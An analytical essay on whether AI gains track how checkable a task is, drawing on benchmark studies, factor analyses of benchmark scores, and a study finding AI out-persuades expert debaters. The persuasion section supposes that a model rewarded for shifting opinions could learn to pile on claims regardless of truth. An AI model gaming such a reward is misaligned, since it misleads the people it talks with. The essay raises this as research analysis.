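The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose professionals find four kinds of task equally hard, and graders record the share of a model's outputs they would accept. Last year's model was trained without reinforcement learning that used automatic checks.

| Task | Checkable | Lab spending | Last year's model | This year's, before reinforcement learning | This year's, after it |
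|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | Yes | High | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| Planning staff rotas | Yes | Low | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Advising on contracts | No | High | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Writing eulogies | No | Low | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Bug fixing gained 45 points and eulogies gained 10. A careless tester would attribute the whole 35-point difference to checkability.

Pretraining accounts for 10 points of the 35-point difference between bug fixing and eulogies, because it raised bug fixing by 15 points and eulogies by 5. Reinforcement learning accounts for the other 25, because it raised bug fixing by 30 points and eulogies by 5. To separate the effect of checkability from that of spending, the tester compares tasks with equal spending. Bug fixing gained 15 points more than contract advice, and rotas gained 10 more than eulogies, so checkability adds 12.5 points on average. Comparing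 equally checkable tasks shows that spending also adds 12.5. Checkability therefore explains a little over a third of the 35-point difference.

With 100 tasks of each kind, chance would typically move the 12.5-point estimate by six or seven points, so a real test would need several hundred. Even then, some of the effect attributed to spending may be due to checkability, if labs spend more on work that is easy to check.

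### Where gains have followed checks

Nobody has run the full test, but McFadyen and colleagues came close to running its fifth step. They tested three generations of models from each of two companies under one protocol, with five attempts per task in each condition. They count a task as unlocked if the model solves it in at least two attempts, and they define reliability as how often the model succeeds on unlocked tasks. The table shows how strongly each measure rose with model generation. Its numbers come from a statistical model and are useful mainly for comparing the rows.

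| Benchmark | Check | Tasks unlocked | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Program | +0.63 | +0.61 |
| Hacking exercises | Hidden string to find | +0.49 | +0.22 |
| TerminalBench | Tests | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stored answer and model judge | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| HealthBench | Physicians' rubric and model judge | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests | +0.04 | +0.10 |

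The order mostly fits the forecast, except for SWE-Bench Pro. It has automatic tests, yet newer models solved few additional tasks. Faulty tasks, which OpenAI estimated at about 30% of the benchmark, may have limited the gains. The FrontierMath row is based on only 12 problems, and the hacking exercises used a partly different set of models. The comparison also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining or spending.

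Comparing parts of a single job removes some of these differences, since the same customers want every part. For AI-assisted programming, Michels and colleagues conclude that checkability matters more than difficulty. Writing tests is an example. In an early study, 45.3% of model-written tests ran and passed when the model had existing tests to imitate, compared with 7.5% when it had none. Coding agents have largely overcome that problem because they can run a test, read the error and try again. But their tests still catch fewer bugs than tests written by people, and running a test on working code doesn't show whether it would catch a bug.

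Documentation follows a similar pattern. In one study that Michels and colleagues cite, raters found model-written descriptions of code at least as good as the developers' own in 86.5% of cases. In another, about a fifth of the comments that early models wrote contained a false statement, which the standard automatic measures missed. Several of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the weaknesses may have shrunk.

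The example of writing tests supports the forecast less than it seems to. A builder could check this part of the job automatically by planting bugs in a program and rewarding tests that catch them. Models may be weak at it because few people have built this check, rather than because it can't be built.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's abilities uneven within checkable work. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that training with automatic rewards can raise a model's overall score while lowering its success on particular problems, including basic ones. Every problem had a check, so checkability can't explain which ones the model got worse at.

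### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which we would not expect if reinforcement learning produced separate spikes in ability. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

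Because of this agreement, the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine 41 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures how much one number can capture, using an earlier set of 39 benchmarks. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum captures about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight of similar size. The analysis had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened the shared pattern.

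The second component was borderline significant. It separated several OpenAI models from Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

Part of the shared pattern comes from time, because a model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 at almost everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over release dates from five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. (These shares are higher than Epoch AI's partly because five similar tests have less to disagree about.)

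Krakauer also looked for a change when companies began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next group, and 64% among those released from September 2024. The decline fits the forecast, but the last group contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. The best models had also nearly reached the maximum on some of those tests, so the remaining differences were partly noise. Krakauer treats the result as unconfirmed.

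Models' abilities can be uneven even when their scores share a strong common factor, because correlations don't depend on the size of the gains. Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 12 and 14 in essay writing. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet the gap between them grows from 10 points to 66. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component also mostly have answer keys or tests, so the factor is weak evidence about work that lacks them. The factor is evidence against the stronger idea that models acquire each checkable skill separately.

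Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

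Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, to see whether their scores still follow the common factor, but outsiders can't be sure what a model has trained on. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

### Persuasion without a simple check

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that persuasion doesn't lag. The simplest reading of the forecast implies that it should, because no program can tell whether an argument will change a particular person's mind. People in the study rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed the ratings, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

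| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

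Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely.

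Tying with elite debaters at their own pace is still expert-level performance, and it is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI stays well below human experts at skills without simple checks. But the study compared AI with people, not with earlier models, so it doesn't show that AI improved as fast at persuasion as at mathematics.

Persuasion is also partly checkable. Each conversation produces a number, although it is noisy and takes a person's time to collect. The study doesn't show that any lab trained on such numbers. Models may have learned to persuade by imitating the many arguments in pretraining text, or from training on human preferences, and Karpathy's account allows for skills gained through imitation or generalisation.

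Opinion change would also be a bad reward. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up. A model trained on this reward could learn to make more claims whether or not they were true. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Checking whether persuasion lasts would be as slow as checking many business decisions.

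### Whether new checks flatten the profile

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a model trained on coding, office work, visual design and security in one run. For office tasks, a program checked some items on a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a model judge checked the rest. Grading for open-ended design combined rubrics with comparisons between attempts. The model's scores rose steadily on four benchmarks, one for each field. This supports the idea that builders can improve a model's weaker abilities by adding checks, although two of the four benchmarks were Xiaomi's own.

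All four fields had training tasks, so the run doesn't show what happens to abilities in fields without them. Skills may carry over from one field to another, which would make abilities less uneven even where nobody has built automatic checks. A tester could measure this by also testing a few kinds of work that the training tasks left out.

A profile can also look flatter because models are near the maximum score on some tests. GPT-6 Astra is close to the maximum on FrontierMath, while most of the scale on legal benchmarks is still unused. If the best models keep improving at mathematics, the published gap between the two fields will shrink even as the real gap grows. The test needs problems hard enough to keep the best models well below the maximum score.

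Adding checks can also shift the unevenness from between fields to within one, as when the answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became more complete but less accurate. A benchmark that used the same kind of rubric would show medicine catching up with other fields. Testers should therefore score several qualities separately, including some that the training reward left out.

### What each position predicts

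Some people expect the spikes in ability to persist because they think some work will never have a good check. Others expect the gaps between the spikes to fill in as builders find checks for more fields. Still others think the pattern mostly reflects what people measure and pay for. All three groups agree about much of today's evidence, but they predict different results from a controlled test.

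| Observation | Spikes persist | Spikes fill in | Measurement and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between matched tasks over several model generations | Widens | Narrows as checks spread | No lasting gap when spending and grading are equal |
| Heavy spending on a field without a good check | Small gains | Small gains until someone builds a check | Large gains |
| A first good check, with spending unchanged | Faster gains, but few fields can get one | Faster gains in most fields | Little change |
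| Models from different labs | Similar strengths | Similar strengths, with fewer weak fields | Strengths that follow each lab's priorities |

The evidence on persuasion fits poorly with the first position, and the Claude pattern favours the third. The second has some support from law, where Harvey's reinforcement learning run more than doubled the share of criteria a model met. But the run used the same kind of rubric for both the reward and the test, so it can't show how much the model's legal work improved in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

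How long any flattening lasts would also depend on spending. In Epoch AI's contingent world, companies have to pay for each improvement in each field, so models would keep getting better at many things at once only while revenue and investment keep growing. A slowdown in spending would then affect checkable and uncheckable fields alike. If spikes instead come mainly from checkability, fields with cheap checks should continue to improve on a smaller budget while the others stall.

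Law could provide an early test between the second and third positions, since Harvey published its benchmark's tasks and criteria in 2026. Researchers could have lawyers grade models released before and after publication on legal work unlike the benchmark's tasks, then compare the gains with those on matched work from a profession that has no such collection. Faster gains in law would fit the second position, provided that labs hadn't also raised their spending on law. Researchers would need spending figures from the labs or their suppliers to check this.
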